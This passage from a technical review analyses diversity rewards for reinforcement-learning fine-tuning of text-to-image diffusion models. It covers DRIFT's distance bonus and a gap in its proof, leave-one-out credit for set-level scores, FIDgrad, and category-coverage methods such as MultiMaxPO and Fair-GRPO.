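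In this example, the bonus trains the model to stop producing a distinct kind of image. Counting kinds of image, as DiverseGRPO does, could avoid this if the clustering put the three-quarter view in its own cluster. A bonus based on distance to the nearest sibling would also favor the three-quarter view if that view were rare. Like mean pairwise distance, DRIFT can also score two tight clusters as highly as an even spread.

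### Selecting similar images and adding noise to the prompt

DRIFT has two other components. The first is reward-concentrated sampling. The generator makes 2G candidate images, and the trainer looks for the most compact group of G among them. It adds up the DreamSim distances from each candidate to its G − 1 nearest neighbours, then trains on the candidate with the smallest sum and that candidate's neighbours. Despite the name, the selection doesn't use rewards. Liu and colleagues found that compact groups tend to have higher average rewards with less spread.

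Discarding the most unusual images helps protect variety, possibly because it spares them a penalty. Suppose 13 of 16 candidates are side views and three are front views of lower quality. The most compact eight will normally all be side views, so training neither rewards the front views for being different nor penalises them for their quality. Plain GRPO would penalise them, so leaving them out could slow the decline of front views. However, leaving them out also prevents the bonus from promoting front views in such a group.

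Liu and colleagues tested the selection on SD1.5 with 16 candidates per prompt. Training on the selected eight gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.582 and a reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for training on all 16. The benefit therefore doesn't come just from generating more images. Each epoch took 28% longer with the selection than without it.

The second component adds Gaussian noise to the prompt embedding during training. The noise is strongest in the early denoising steps and disappears in the later ones. The idea comes from CADS, which adds such noise only at test time. Liu and colleagues found that noise during training increased variety even when they left it out at test time, whereas noise at test time alone had no noticeable effect.

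### How much the bonus contributes

Liu and colleagues tried all seven combinations of the three components on SD1.5 with PickScore. The table gives the reported percentage improvements in diversity at similar reward and in reward at similar diversity.

| Components | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | 9 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
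| Concentrated sampling | 24 | 29 | 7 | 8 | 46 |
| Distance bonus | 50 | 29 | 49 | 22 | 55 |
| Noise and sampling | 30 | 31 | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Noise and bonus | 60 | 51 | 26 | 18 | 81 |
| Sampling and bonus | 65 | 59 | 49 | 28 | 80 |
| All three | 84 | 87 | 50 | 31 | 127 |

When each of the three components was used alone, the distance bonus gave the largest gains on every measure except CLIP diversity, where it roughly matched concentrated sampling. Combining the bonus with prompt noise reduced the gains in recall and the Vendi score, but using all three components together gave the best results on all five measures.

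The sizes of the gains are less reliable than their order. The bonus's 55% gain in reward matches a rise from 0.593 under plain GRPO to 0.919. A 127% gain from the same baseline would give 1.35, but Liu and colleagues normalise rewards to between 0 and 1. At least some rows must therefore use a different baseline, perhaps an earlier GRPO checkpoint with similar diversity.

The bonus-only row also matches the main comparison with other methods, where DRIFT has a DreamSim diversity of 0.570 and plain GRPO has 0.380. The main comparison therefore seems to test the bonus without DRIFT's other components, at least in this setting. The next table shows how much of the diversity lost under plain GRPO each method preserved.

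| Model and quality reward | DiverseGRPO | GARDO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | 19% | 21% | 52% |
| SD1.5, HPSv2 | 20% | 21% | 46% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23% | 25% | 34% |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 8% | 9% | 23% |

DRIFT kept more DreamSim diversity than the other two methods in every setting, while GRPO with a KL penalty avoided at most 10% of the diversity loss. But DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so it has an advantage on this measure, and its lead was smaller on most other measures. Because of the matching described above, a method's diversity and reward figures may come from different checkpoints. The same may be true of the results from *Beyond the Dirac Delta* given earlier for DiverseGRPO and GARDO.

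The SD1.5 training prompts covered only 45 common animals. Liu and colleagues used more complex scenes for SD3.5-M, where the benefit was smaller. They list one random seed for all settings, so their error ranges probably don't show how much repeated training runs would differ.

Passaro and colleagues provide further evidence that the distance bonus helps preserve diversity. They trained SD3.5-M on GenEval three times with their version of the bonus, using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from DRIFT's and leaving out the two techniques that DRIFT combines with it. When the models first reached a task score of 0.96, their diversity averaged 0.225, compared with 0.174 without the bonus at the same KL weight and 0.302 for the base model. They measured diversity with a part of DreamSim that the bonus hadn't used.

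Liu and colleagues also varied λ. A very small value preserved too little diversity, and a very large one limited the quality reward. Added bonuses usually involve this trade-off, but their theorem implies that λ does not affect which model is best.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The theorem relies on potential-based shaping, a way of giving a learning system extra rewards as guidance without changing its goal. Suppose a simulated cyclist earns points for every metre towards a destination but loses none for riding away. Riding in circles would then earn points forever. Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and paying only for changes:

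extra reward for going from s to s′ = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a cyclist who returns to the same place has gained and lost the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that such extra rewards preserve the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any other addition may change the optimal policy unless it only rescales the reward.

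Tasks that end need an extra condition. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy influences the final state but not the first, so if some final states have a higher potential than others, the policy can earn more by reaching them. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) therefore requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. Any other constant also works if all episodes have the same length, as they do in denoising.

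### Where the proof fails

Liu and colleagues use an image's diversity d as its potential, even when the image is half-finished. They take the diversity of the starting noise to be zero, so the sum reduces to γ^T · d(x_0), where x_0 is the finished image. They present this as an advantage, because the trainer never has to measure the diversity of half-finished images. But the result is an ordinary bonus at the end of the episode. The final potential is the distance that DRIFT rewards, so it is neither zero nor constant.

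Their proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which the value Q of an action is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Liu and colleagues subtract λ · d(s) from both sides and rearrange. Q − λ · d then satisfies the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonus. Since λ · d(s) is the same for every action available in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

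This argument is sound for every step except the last. A finished image has no next action, so its future value must be zero with or without the bonus. The proof instead gives it a future value of −λ · d(x_0), which amounts to a penalty for the image's diversity after the episode ends. This penalty would cancel the bonus exactly, but DRIFT never applies it.

Setting the final potential to zero would make the theorem valid, but the bonus would no longer affect training. The extra rewards for each image would add up to minus the diversity of the starting noise, which Liu and colleagues assume to be zero, and GRPO uses only the total for each image.

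The argument has a second gap. The theorem treats d as a fixed property of one image's state, but an image's distance from its siblings depends on what else the model generates. The same front view gets a large bonus in a group of side views and a small one among other front views. Even if the state were defined as the whole group of images, the final potential would still vary.

### A counterexample with two images

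Suppose a model can produce only two images, with rewards 1.0 and 0.9 and a distance of 1 between them. It produces the better one with probability p, the groups contain two images, and λ = 0.5. The average quality reward is 0.9 + 0.1p. The two images differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average reward including the bonus is

0.9 + 0.1p + 0.5 · 2p(1 − p) = 0.9 + 1.1p − p²

This is highest at p = 0.55, where it equals 1.2025. Always producing the better image gives 1.0. Without the bonus, p = 1 is the unique optimum, so the bonus has changed the optimal policy. The same holds for larger groups, because the average distance between two randomly chosen images doesn't depend on group size.

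The example describes the optimum of the reward, which GRPO would not reach exactly. In a group of two, both images are the same distance from their only sibling, so they get the same bonus, and it cancels when the trainer subtracts the average. In a large group, each image gets credit for its own distance but not for making its siblings more distinct. Without separate normalisation, this would lead to 60% rather than 55%. Passaro and colleagues' derivation gives the same result, because rewarding each image for its average distance is equivalent to maximising only half of the group's average distance.

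They also work out the optimum when there is a KL penalty:

π*(x) is proportional to π_base(x) · exp((r(x) + λ · d(x))/β)

Here d(x) is the average distance from x to images drawn from π*, so π* appears on both sides of the equation. If the base model produces the two images equally often and β = 0.02, the better image makes up 99.3% of samples at the optimum without the bonus and 59% with λ = 0.5.

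### Why a neutral bonus could not prevent collapse

When one image has the highest reward and there is no KL penalty, complete collapse onto that image would remain optimal under a bonus that changed no optimum. The bonus could still slow the collapse or keep outputs more varied along the way, so stopping early might give a better model, but longer training would tend to remove that benefit. Even if several images tied for the highest reward, a model that always produced one of them would score as highly with such a bonus as a model that produced them all.

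Liu and colleagues claim only that DRIFT reduces collapse during training, and they accept that the optimum still collapses as β approaches zero. This concession is too pessimistic for DRIFT's summed reward, because in the two-image example the optimum with the bonus includes both images even when β is zero.

That variety lowers the average quality reward to 0.955 at p = 0.55, compared with 1.0 for the collapsed model, and a larger λ would lower it further. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor quality rewards at high λ to interference with convergence, but a shifted optimum would also lower them, and longer training would not correct that. They also justify the upper bound on distances by warning that a model may pursue diversity at the expense of its main task, although no optimal model could gain by doing so if the theorem applied.

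## How credit for a set is divided among its images

In the two-image example, DRIFT's bonus missed the best split because an image gets no credit for making the other images in its group more distinct. Any set-level reward raises the same problem. F gives one number for a group of G images, but the policy gradient needs a weight for each image, and then for each of that image's denoising steps.

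### The gradient of a set's score

Suppose the model draws the G images independently and produces image x with probability π(x). The average of F is then a sum over all possible groups, in which each group contributes F times π(x_1) · ... · π(x_G). Only these probabilities depend on the network's parameters, and the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This gives

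∇ average(F) = average of [F(x_1, ..., x_G) · (∇ log π(x_1) + ... + ∇ log π(x_G))]

For a diffusion model, the sum of ∇ log p over an image's denoising steps takes the place of ∇ log π.

Under this formula, the trainer scores a group and reinforces every image in it equally. If seven side views and one front view score well for variety, each side view gets as much reinforcement as the front view. The update is right only on average, because front views appear in high-scoring groups more often than side views do. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to the number of samples in the group. With an ordinary average of individual rewards, more samples reduce the variance.

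The derivation requires independent draws. GARDO's 24 images share their starting noise, so they are independent only given that noise. The formula still holds, but F then measures how much images from the same seed differ, whereas a user who asks for several pictures normally gets different seeds.

### Why a shared score cancels

Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, so a reward that all G images share cancels out. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, and *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) describes it in flow models, where training stalls regardless of image quality.

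Subtracting the mean is harmless when each image has its own reward. For G images, r_i − mean(r) equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between r_i and the average reward of the other images, so the subtraction only rescales the comparison. When all the images share one score, the mean equals that score, so subtracting it cancels the signal the trainer wanted to use.

One solution is to generate several groups for each prompt and compare their scores. With four groups of eight images, the trainer would subtract the average F of the other three groups from each group's F. This requires 32 images to produce four scores, and every image in a group still gets the same weight. The alternative is to compute a separate credit for each image.

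### Leaving one image out

Individual credit relies on being able to subtract a baseline b from the weight of image i without changing the expected gradient. This works for any number b that doesn't depend on image i, because b · ∇ log π(x_i) is zero on average. The average of ∇ log π(x) is the sum of π(x) · ∇ log π(x) over all images, which equals the derivative of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is 0.

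The score of the group without image i is such a number, since it depends only on the siblings. Subtracting it gives leave-one-out credit:

credit of image i = F(all G images) − F(the other G − 1 images)

Although each image has its own baseline, the sum of each image's credit times its ∇ log π term is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average F. Tang and colleagues prove this for language models, but nothing in the proof is specific to text.

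The proof also doesn't require credits to be positive, so the negative credits from Miao and colleagues' MMD reward leave the expected gradient correct.

The table shows leave-one-out credits for groups of eight images under three scores: the number of views present, the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score. The distance between two images is 0 if they have the same view and 1 if they have different views.

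| Group of eight | Image | Number of views | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 side, 1 front | Front view | +1 | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| | Each side view | 0 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 6 side, 2 front | Each front view | 0 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| | Each side view | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 4 side, 4 front | Each image | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |

When a set is scored by its number of distinct views, the only front view in a group gets all the credit, but two front views get none because removing either one would not lower the score. Mean distance and the Vendi score keep giving more credit to the rarer view until both views are equally common. If all eight images are side views, every image gets zero credit under all three scores, so the trainer has nothing to reinforce, even though variety is most needed in such groups.

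### What subtracting the average credit changes

If a trainer passes these credits to GRPO as rewards, GRPO subtracts a mean again. This mean depends on image i, so the argument about baselines no longer applies. Tang and colleagues show that the update then follows the gradient of the average score for G − 1 images instead of G. With F as the number of views and a 10% share of front views, the average score is 1.57 for eight images and 1.52 for seven, so the two objectives are almost the same. But in a group of two, the objective becomes the score of a single image, which can't reward variety. This is also why the distance bonus had no effect on groups of two in the DRIFT example.

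GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a group with seven side views and one front view, the credits take only two values, and whatever those values are, standardising them gives +2.65 for the front view and −0.38 for each side view. All three scores in the table therefore give that group the same advantages. The division removes both the Vendi score's larger credit and its tendency to give smaller credits as the images become more alike. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) leave out this division in *Poly-EPO* and criticise another method for dividing by the standard deviation of its set scores.

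### Why distance from siblings counts half

DRIFT doesn't use leave-one-out credit. It rewards each image for its average distance d_i from its siblings, and the average of d_i over the group is the mean pairwise distance D. To see how the two are related, take one pair of images with distance δ(x_1, x_2). The gradient of its average is

average of [δ(x_1, x_2) · ∇ log π(x_1)] + average of [δ(x_1, x_2) · ∇ log π(x_2)]

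The two terms are equal because both images come from the same model and the distance is symmetric. When the trainer rewards x_1 for its distance from x_2, the update contains only the first term. It treats x_2 as fixed, although x_2 also changes as the model learns. Rewarding individual distances therefore gives half the gradient of the mean pairwise distance, and doubling λ makes up the difference.

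Subtracting the group's mean reduces the effect further in small groups. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it multiplies the weight on mean pairwise distance, relative to quality, by (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)), where G is the group size. This factor is 0 for groups of two, 0.33 for four, 0.43 for eight and close to 0.5 for large groups. In the two-image example with λ = 0.5, training would settle at 65% side views with groups of four, 62% with groups of eight and 60% with very large groups.

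For mean distance, leave-one-out credit turns out to be almost the same calculation. Removing image i from the average over all pairs gives

credit of image i = 2 · (d_i − D)/(G − 2)

An image's leave-one-out credit is proportional to its average distance minus the group's mean. For the group of four in the DRIFT example, with distances of 0.17, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.30, the credits are −0.05 for each side view, +0.01 for the front view and +0.08 for the distorted face. If a trainer already subtracts the group's mean from the distances, switching to leave-one-out credit only changes λ.

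This works because mean distance is a sum over pairs. Determinants and Vendi scores depend on how all the images relate to each other, so an image's average distance doesn't determine its contribution. Consider two of the sets of four compared earlier. One contains two pairs of duplicates, and in the other every two images have a similarity of 1/3. Each image in both sets has an average distance of 0.667 from its siblings, so a distance bonus would be the same in both sets for any λ. But an image's leave-one-out credit for the Vendi score is 0.11 in the first set and 0.76 in the second.

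Maxima differ even more from averages. If F is the highest reward in the group, removing an image matters only if it is the best one. Tang and colleagues show that the best sample's credit is its lead over the second best, and every other sample gets zero. (MultiMaxPO uses a related max@K estimator to reward coverage of named categories.)

### The dispute over a shared signal

Some researchers reject leave-one-out credit for set-level rewards. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) proposes set reinforcement learning, in which every member of a set must receive the same learning signal, so that a failed attempt at something new can share credit for the set's success. Its "polychromic" score multiplies a set's average reward by its diversity, so a set needs both to score well. Orney and colleagues apply the idea to language models and write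 that leave-one-out estimators are "disallowed" because they give members of a set different credit. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection.

A shared signal and leave-one-out credit both start from the same formula for the gradient of F and subtract baselines that average to zero. Their expected gradients are therefore the same, so the objection can't concern the expected gradient. Hamid and colleagues define set reinforcement learning as covering problems that no fixed reward for single samples can express. This property belongs to F and remains under leave-one-out credit, since the credit for a front view still depends on the other images in the group.

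Leave-one-out credit also doesn't prevent a failed but unusual attempt from earning a reward. Suppose a group contains three side views that satisfy the prompt and one front view that doesn't. If diversity is the number of kinds divided by the number of samples, as in *Poly-EPO*, the set scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Without the front view it scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.333, and without one of the side views it scores 0.444. The failed front view therefore gets +0.04, and each successful side view gets −0.07. This may help with a mathematical problem, where a new strategy can fail several times before it works. In an image generator, it could reward a distorted face for being different, which is the problem GARDO is designed to avoid.

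Orney and colleagues also give each answer its own credit in practice. They draw eight answers per prompt, score all 70 possible sets of four, and subtract the average score from each set's score. An answer's credit is the average of these differences over the 35 sets that contain it, so two answers to the same prompt usually get different credits.

This method is closely related to leave-one-out credit. If the trainer draws N samples and forms sets of N − 1, each sample is missing from exactly one set. Its credit under *Poly-EPO* then equals its leave-one-out credit minus the group's average leave-one-out credit, all divided by N − 1. If the sets contain all N samples, there is only one set, so every credit is zero, as with a shared score in GRPO. The proof in *Poly-EPO* shows that the expected update is the true gradient multiplied by (N/n − 1), where n is the size of the sets, and this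 factor is zero when n = N.

Suppose a set scores 1 if it contains at least one correct answer and 0 otherwise. Set reinforcement learning then gives wrong answers negative credit on average, whereas leave-one-out credit gives them zero. But correct answers also get less credit under set reinforcement learning. With sets of four and a 25% chance that each answer is correct, the average credits under set reinforcement learning are +0.32 for correct answers and −0.11 for wrong ones, compared with +0.42 and 0 under leave-one-out. The expected update depends only on the gap between the two credits, which is 0.42 under both methods.

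Neither a shared signal nor leave-one-out credit is always less noisy. Suppose 10% of a model's images are front views, each group contains eight images, and F is the number of different views in a group. A shared signal, F minus its known average, gives every image in every group a nonzero weight. Leave-one-out credit is zero except when a view appears exactly once, which happens in about 38% of groups. If different images change the network's parameters in unrelated ways, the noise depends on the sum of the squared weights, which averages 1.96 per group with the shared signal and 0.38 with leave-one-out credit.

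The order reverses if the model has only one adjustable number, the log-odds of a front view. The average update is 0.34 with either method, but its standard deviation is 0.23 with the shared signal and 0.44 with leave-one-out credit. In a real network, images with the same view probably have partly similar effects on the parameters, so a real network would fall between these two cases. The calculation also slightly favors the shared signal, because a trainer would have to estimate the average of F from additional groups.

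### Evidence from language models and grid worlds

The published experiments don't show whether sharing credit among the members of a set helps. In mathematical reasoning, Orney and colleagues compare their method, *Poly-EPO*, with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a bonus for answers from small clusters. Given 32 or more attempts per problem, both baselines solved fewer problems than the base model. *Poly-EPO* did better, and the number of different strategies among its correct answers rose during training, while it stayed about flat with the cluster bonus. But the two methods differ in what they reward as well as in how they assign credit, since *Poly-EPO* multiplies reward by diversity and the cluster bonus is added to the reward.

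*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out credit directly. It computes m, each answer's average similarity to the other answers, and defines the diversity of a set as the average of −log(1 + m). It then multiplies each answer's leave-one-out credit by λ and adds the result to that answer's GRPO advantage. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. In a separate arithmetic puzzle, with seven answers per prompt in training, the model found at least two correct solutions for 415 problems, up from 351.

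These results show that leave-one-out credit can work, but Li and colleagues don't compare it with a shared signal or with a simple bonus for average distance. They contrast their set-level score with pairwise methods, though the two are similar. They derive the effect of adding a little more of one answer to the model's output, and split this effect into the answer's own novelty and the novelty it takes away from similar answers. If the score used −m instead of −log(1 + m), these two parts would be equal, as in the halving result.

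The logarithm makes the credit for an image's own novelty and the credit for its effect on other images slightly unequal in the two-view example. If 90% of images are side views, a front view leads a side view by 0.55 from its own novelty and 0.38 from its effect on other images, so novelty accounts for 59% of the lead. If 60% are side views, novelty accounts for 60% of the lead. Rewarding only each image's own novelty and adjusting λ would give nearly the same update. The difference could be larger when images form many overlapping kinds.

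All of these experiments use language models, except those of Hamid and colleagues on polychromic objectives, which use grid worlds and a graph puzzle. The gradient formulas also apply to images, because they require only independent samples from the same prompt. The gains in accuracy don't carry over in the same way, because most images, unlike mathematical answers, aren't right or wrong.

### FIDgrad: credit from a small change in the distribution

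Leave-one-out credit is impractical for FID because removing one image from tens of thousands would hardly change the score. Subset-replace gives 50 images a shared reward. In October 2026, *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* introduced FIDgrad, which rewards each image individually by the rate at which FID would fall if the model's output contained slightly more of that image.

Let z be the image's Inception embedding, μ_g and Σ_g the mean and covariance of the generated embeddings, and μ_r and Σ_r those of real images. With u = z − μ_g, the reward is

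FIDgrad(z) = −2(μ_g − μ_r) · u − uᵀ(I − B)u + Tr((I − B)Σ_g)

The matrix B compares the two spreads and equals the identity matrix I when they match. The first term favors images that move the generated average toward the real one. The other two terms favor unusual images if the generated set varies too little and penalize them if it varies too much.

Unusual images earn a bonus when the generated images vary less than the real ones, and a penalty when they vary more. Suppose there is only one feature and the averages match, but the generated images have a standard deviation of 1 and the real ones 2. Then B is 2 and the reward is u² − 1, so an average image gets −1 and an image two units from the average gets +3. If the generated images instead have a standard deviation of 2 and the real ones 1, the reward is (4 − u²)/2, so an average image gets +2 and an image four units away gets −6.

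The trainer computes the generated mean and covariance from 50,048 images at the start and then updates them with moving averages, so it doesn't need a large new sample for each reward. It scores each new image before updating the averages, so the image doesn't influence its own baseline.

The reported experiment keeps the image generator, MAR-B, frozen and trains a separate network to choose which patches of an ImageNet picture the generator fills in next. Learned ordering lowered FID by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78. The average Fréchet distance in five other embedding spaces, which the reward didn't use, fell by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28, so much of the gain seems to be specific to Inception embeddings.

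In principle, the same reward could train the generator's own weights. However, the update is an approximation because it compares rewards within groups while using moving averages, and the paper acknowledges that it need not lower FID at every step. FIDgrad also might not restore variety within a class, because FID pools all classes.

### Spreading credit over the denoising steps

After assigning credit to an image, the trainer has to divide that credit among the denoising steps. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) is among the papers that criticise Flow-GRPO for dividing it evenly. With a diversity reward, an even split means the credit for a rare front view also reinforces the late steps that added details such as the eyelashes.

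As with a shared set score, splitting credit evenly across steps is correct on average. The noise at a late step is independent of a viewpoint that earlier steps have already fixed. The late step's choices are therefore no more likely to receive a high diversity credit than a low one, and their reinforcement cancels over many images. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* warns that training may penalise good early decisions and reward trivial late ones. This does happen in individual images, and it makes updates noisier and learning slower.

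Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, reduce this noise by scoring intermediate results. At each step they estimate the finished picture from the half-finished one, compute the estimate's PickScore, and assign credit based on how much the score rose or fell. In one of their examples, two images for the same prompt end with nearly equal scores of about 0.90, but each loses quality at a different point. Stepwise credit discourages the steps where quality fell, whereas an even split would treat the two paths almost identically. Savani and colleagues report faster learning and a higher final reward than with Flow-GRPO.

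Applying this to variety would require computing F from the estimated pictures of a whole group at every step. Early estimates are blurry, so an embedding network might produce similar embeddings for pictures that will become a front view and a side view. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) scores only finished images. It adds noise at one chosen step and runs the remaining steps without randomness, so any difference between the finished pictures comes from that step. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a similar method, TreeGRPO, which starts several paths from the same half-finished image.

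These methods divide a score for a single image, but branching could also work with F. If the trainer branches early, the finished pictures can differ in layout, and F measures how much variety that step creates. If the trainer branches late, the pictures share a layout and F reflects only differences in detail. A trainer who wants new viewpoints would therefore put most of the diversity credit on early branches. TempFlow-GRPO already gives early steps more weight because they involve more noise and leave more room for exploration. DiverseGRPO keeps those steps close to the base model, which protects the layouts the model already produces but limits how far a diversity bonus can move it towards layouts it rarely produces.

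## Rewarding coverage of named categories: MultiMaxPO

A trainer who knows which kinds of image a prompt should produce can list them and reward a set for including each one. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues do this in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. Their method, MultiMaxPO, needs a list of categories and a scorer that rates every image from 0 to 1 on each category. It doesn't need reference images or distances between siblings.

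### Take the maximum, then add

For each category, the trainer finds the best score in the set, then adds these best scores:

F = sum over categories d of [max over images i of r_d(x_i)]

where r_d(x_i) is the score of image i for category d.

MultiMaxPO takes the set's best score in each category before adding across categories, and this order matters. Suppose the categories are red, green and blue, and each image's three scores add up to 1. A set with one purely red, one purely green and one purely blue image scores 3, while a set of three purely red images scores 1. If the trainer added up each image's scores first and then took the highest total, every set would score 1.

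The reward produces variety only if an image that scores high in one category must score lower in the others. If a single image could score 1 for all three colors, a set of copies of that image would earn the maximum reward.

If a user wants one of the colors, chosen at random, and picks the best match from the set, F is also the average quality of that match times the number of colors. F is a special case of an objective from *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), which rewards the best of several attempts when the reward itself is uncertain. For language models, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* develops a closely related objective, and *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) treats parts of a task, such as a program's test cases, as separate rewards.

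### Why equal shares are optimal

Suppose every image belongs to exactly one category, and category d has probability q_d. One image misses the category with probability 1 − q_d, so k independent images all miss it with probability (1 − q_d)^k. The category therefore appears in the set with probability

1 − (1 − q_d)^k

and the average of F is the sum of these probabilities. Giving category d slightly more probability raises the sum at the rate k(1 − q_d)^(k−1), which is larger for rarer categories. With sets of four, 90% side views and 10% front views, the rate is 2.92 for front views and 0.004 for side views. Moving probability from the common view to the rare one keeps paying until the two are equal.

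For any k above 1, equal shares are the only optimum. When k = 1, the sum is the total probability, which is always 1, so the reward is the same for every mix. A KL penalty would pull the optimum towards the base model's shares.

Onoda and colleagues also allow a weight for each category, but the weights are not target shares. With two categories weighted 3 to 1, the optimum gives the heavier category a 75% share at a set size of k = 2 and 57% at k = 5. Larger sets bring the optimum closer to equal shares, whatever the weights.

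### Credit in a group of four images

The table shows an invented group of two red images, one green and one purple. The last column averages over smaller sets, as described below.

| Image | Red | Green | Blue | Leave-one-out credit | Credit over sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First red | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second red | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
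| Purple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

The best scores are 0.8 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue, so F is 1.8. The first red image earns only 0.1, its lead over the second, which earns nothing. The purple image is more red than blue, but it earns credit because it has the highest blue score.

Leave-one-out credit is zero for every image that isn't the best at something. To get more information from each group, MultiMaxPO generates more images than the set size k, typically 16 images for sets of five. An image's credit is the average score of all possible sets of k that include it minus the average score of those that don't. In the example, the three sets with the purple image score 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8, an average of 1.63. The one set without it scores 1.6, so its credit is +0.03.

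Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues developed this estimator for language models in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). They start from an image's average improvement over the best of k − 1 siblings. This number is never negative, so on its own it would never discourage any image. They therefore subtract a baseline, the siblings' average improvement. An ordinary baseline would bias the gradient because it compares the siblings with sets that include the image itself, so they leave that image out of those comparisons.

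The resulting credits always add up to zero across the group. When used to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, the baseline reduced an estimate of the gradient's variance by 77%. The group must have at least one more image than each set, since otherwise no set could exclude the image being credited.

MultiMaxPO computes these credits separately for each category, divides each category's credits by their standard deviation, and adds the results for each image. In the example, the division removes the differences between clear and faint examples. The first red, green and purple images each receive a total credit of +0.58, and the second red image receives −1.73. With 16 images and sets of five, more images per category can earn positive credit, but a category with only faint examples still carries as much weight as one with clear examples.

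### Counting labels instead: Fair-GRPO

A simpler approach gives each image one label and rewards the labels that are rare in its group. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use this approach to balance gender, age and race in pictures of people. In their method, Fair-GRPO, an image whose label applies to n of the group's N images gets

ln((N − n)/n) minus the average of this quantity over all categories

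The trainer clips the result to between −5 and +5. In a group of 20 images with 18 women and two men, each image of a man gets +2.20 and each image of a woman gets −2.20. If the numbers are equal, every image gets 0. A variant can target unequal shares directly by replacing N − n with the number of images wanted in the category.

Chen and colleagues measured success with an index from 0 to 1 that combines how evenly the categories appear for neutral prompts and for adjectives that trigger stereotypes. Fair-GRPO raised the index from 0.52 to 0.68 on SD3.5-M and from 0.66 to 0.79 on SD1.5, with little change in image quality. However, the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the index, so the index is not a held-out measure.

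The results also varied by adjective. On SD3.5-M, the evenness of gender rose from 0.05 to 0.45 for "aggressive" but fell from 0.40 to 0.31 for "successful".

Fair-GRPO balances each attribute separately, so a group of half young women and half old men gets a perfect score even though it has no old women or young men. MultiMaxPO can avoid this by using each combination of gender and age as a category.

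### Gaussian modes and seven colors

Onoda and colleagues first tested MultiMaxPO without an image generator. A simple model chose among nine two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, and the rarest began with a probability of 1%. A reward for one preferred cluster concentrated the output on that cluster. MultiMaxPO with k = 16 raised the rarest cluster to 11%, an equal share. By the formula above, this raises the chance that the cluster appears among 16 samples from 15% to about 84%. With k = 1, the balance didn't improve, as the theory predicts.

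The next test used SD3.5-M and seven color categories: red, green, blue, warm, cool, light gray to white, and dark gray to black. A fixed formula divides each pixel among the categories, and an image's scores are the averages over its pixels. Since the seven scores add up to 1, no image can score highly on all of them. During training, the researchers multiplied each color score by the image's PickScore to discourage poor images.

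They then generated 12 images for each test prompt, took the best score for each color, and averaged these scores over colors and prompts. This average was 0.236 for the base model, 0.227 for a GRPO baseline that scores images individually, and 0.370 for MultiMaxPO. Twelve identical images would score 1/7, or 0.143, so the increase is larger when measured from that level than from zero. The increase shows that the credit rule works on a real generator, but the test measures almost the same quantity that training rewarded.

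### Perceived race on SD3.5-M

The main experiment used five categories of perceived race: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. The labels are automatic judgments of how a generated face looks. Training used 1,080 prompts for a photo of a person's face, with scores from CLIP. The test used 200 prompts that named occupations, with 16 images for each prompt.

The Fairness Scores below measure how evenly the images, pooled over all 200 prompts, are split among the categories. A score of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means one category has every image. Training used neither Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, nor FairFace, a face classifier, so both give held-out measures. "Count-based GRPO" is Onoda and colleagues' version of Fair-GRPO's reward.

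| Model | CLIP (training scorer) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 |
| GRPO with individual scores | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 |
| Count-based GRPO | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
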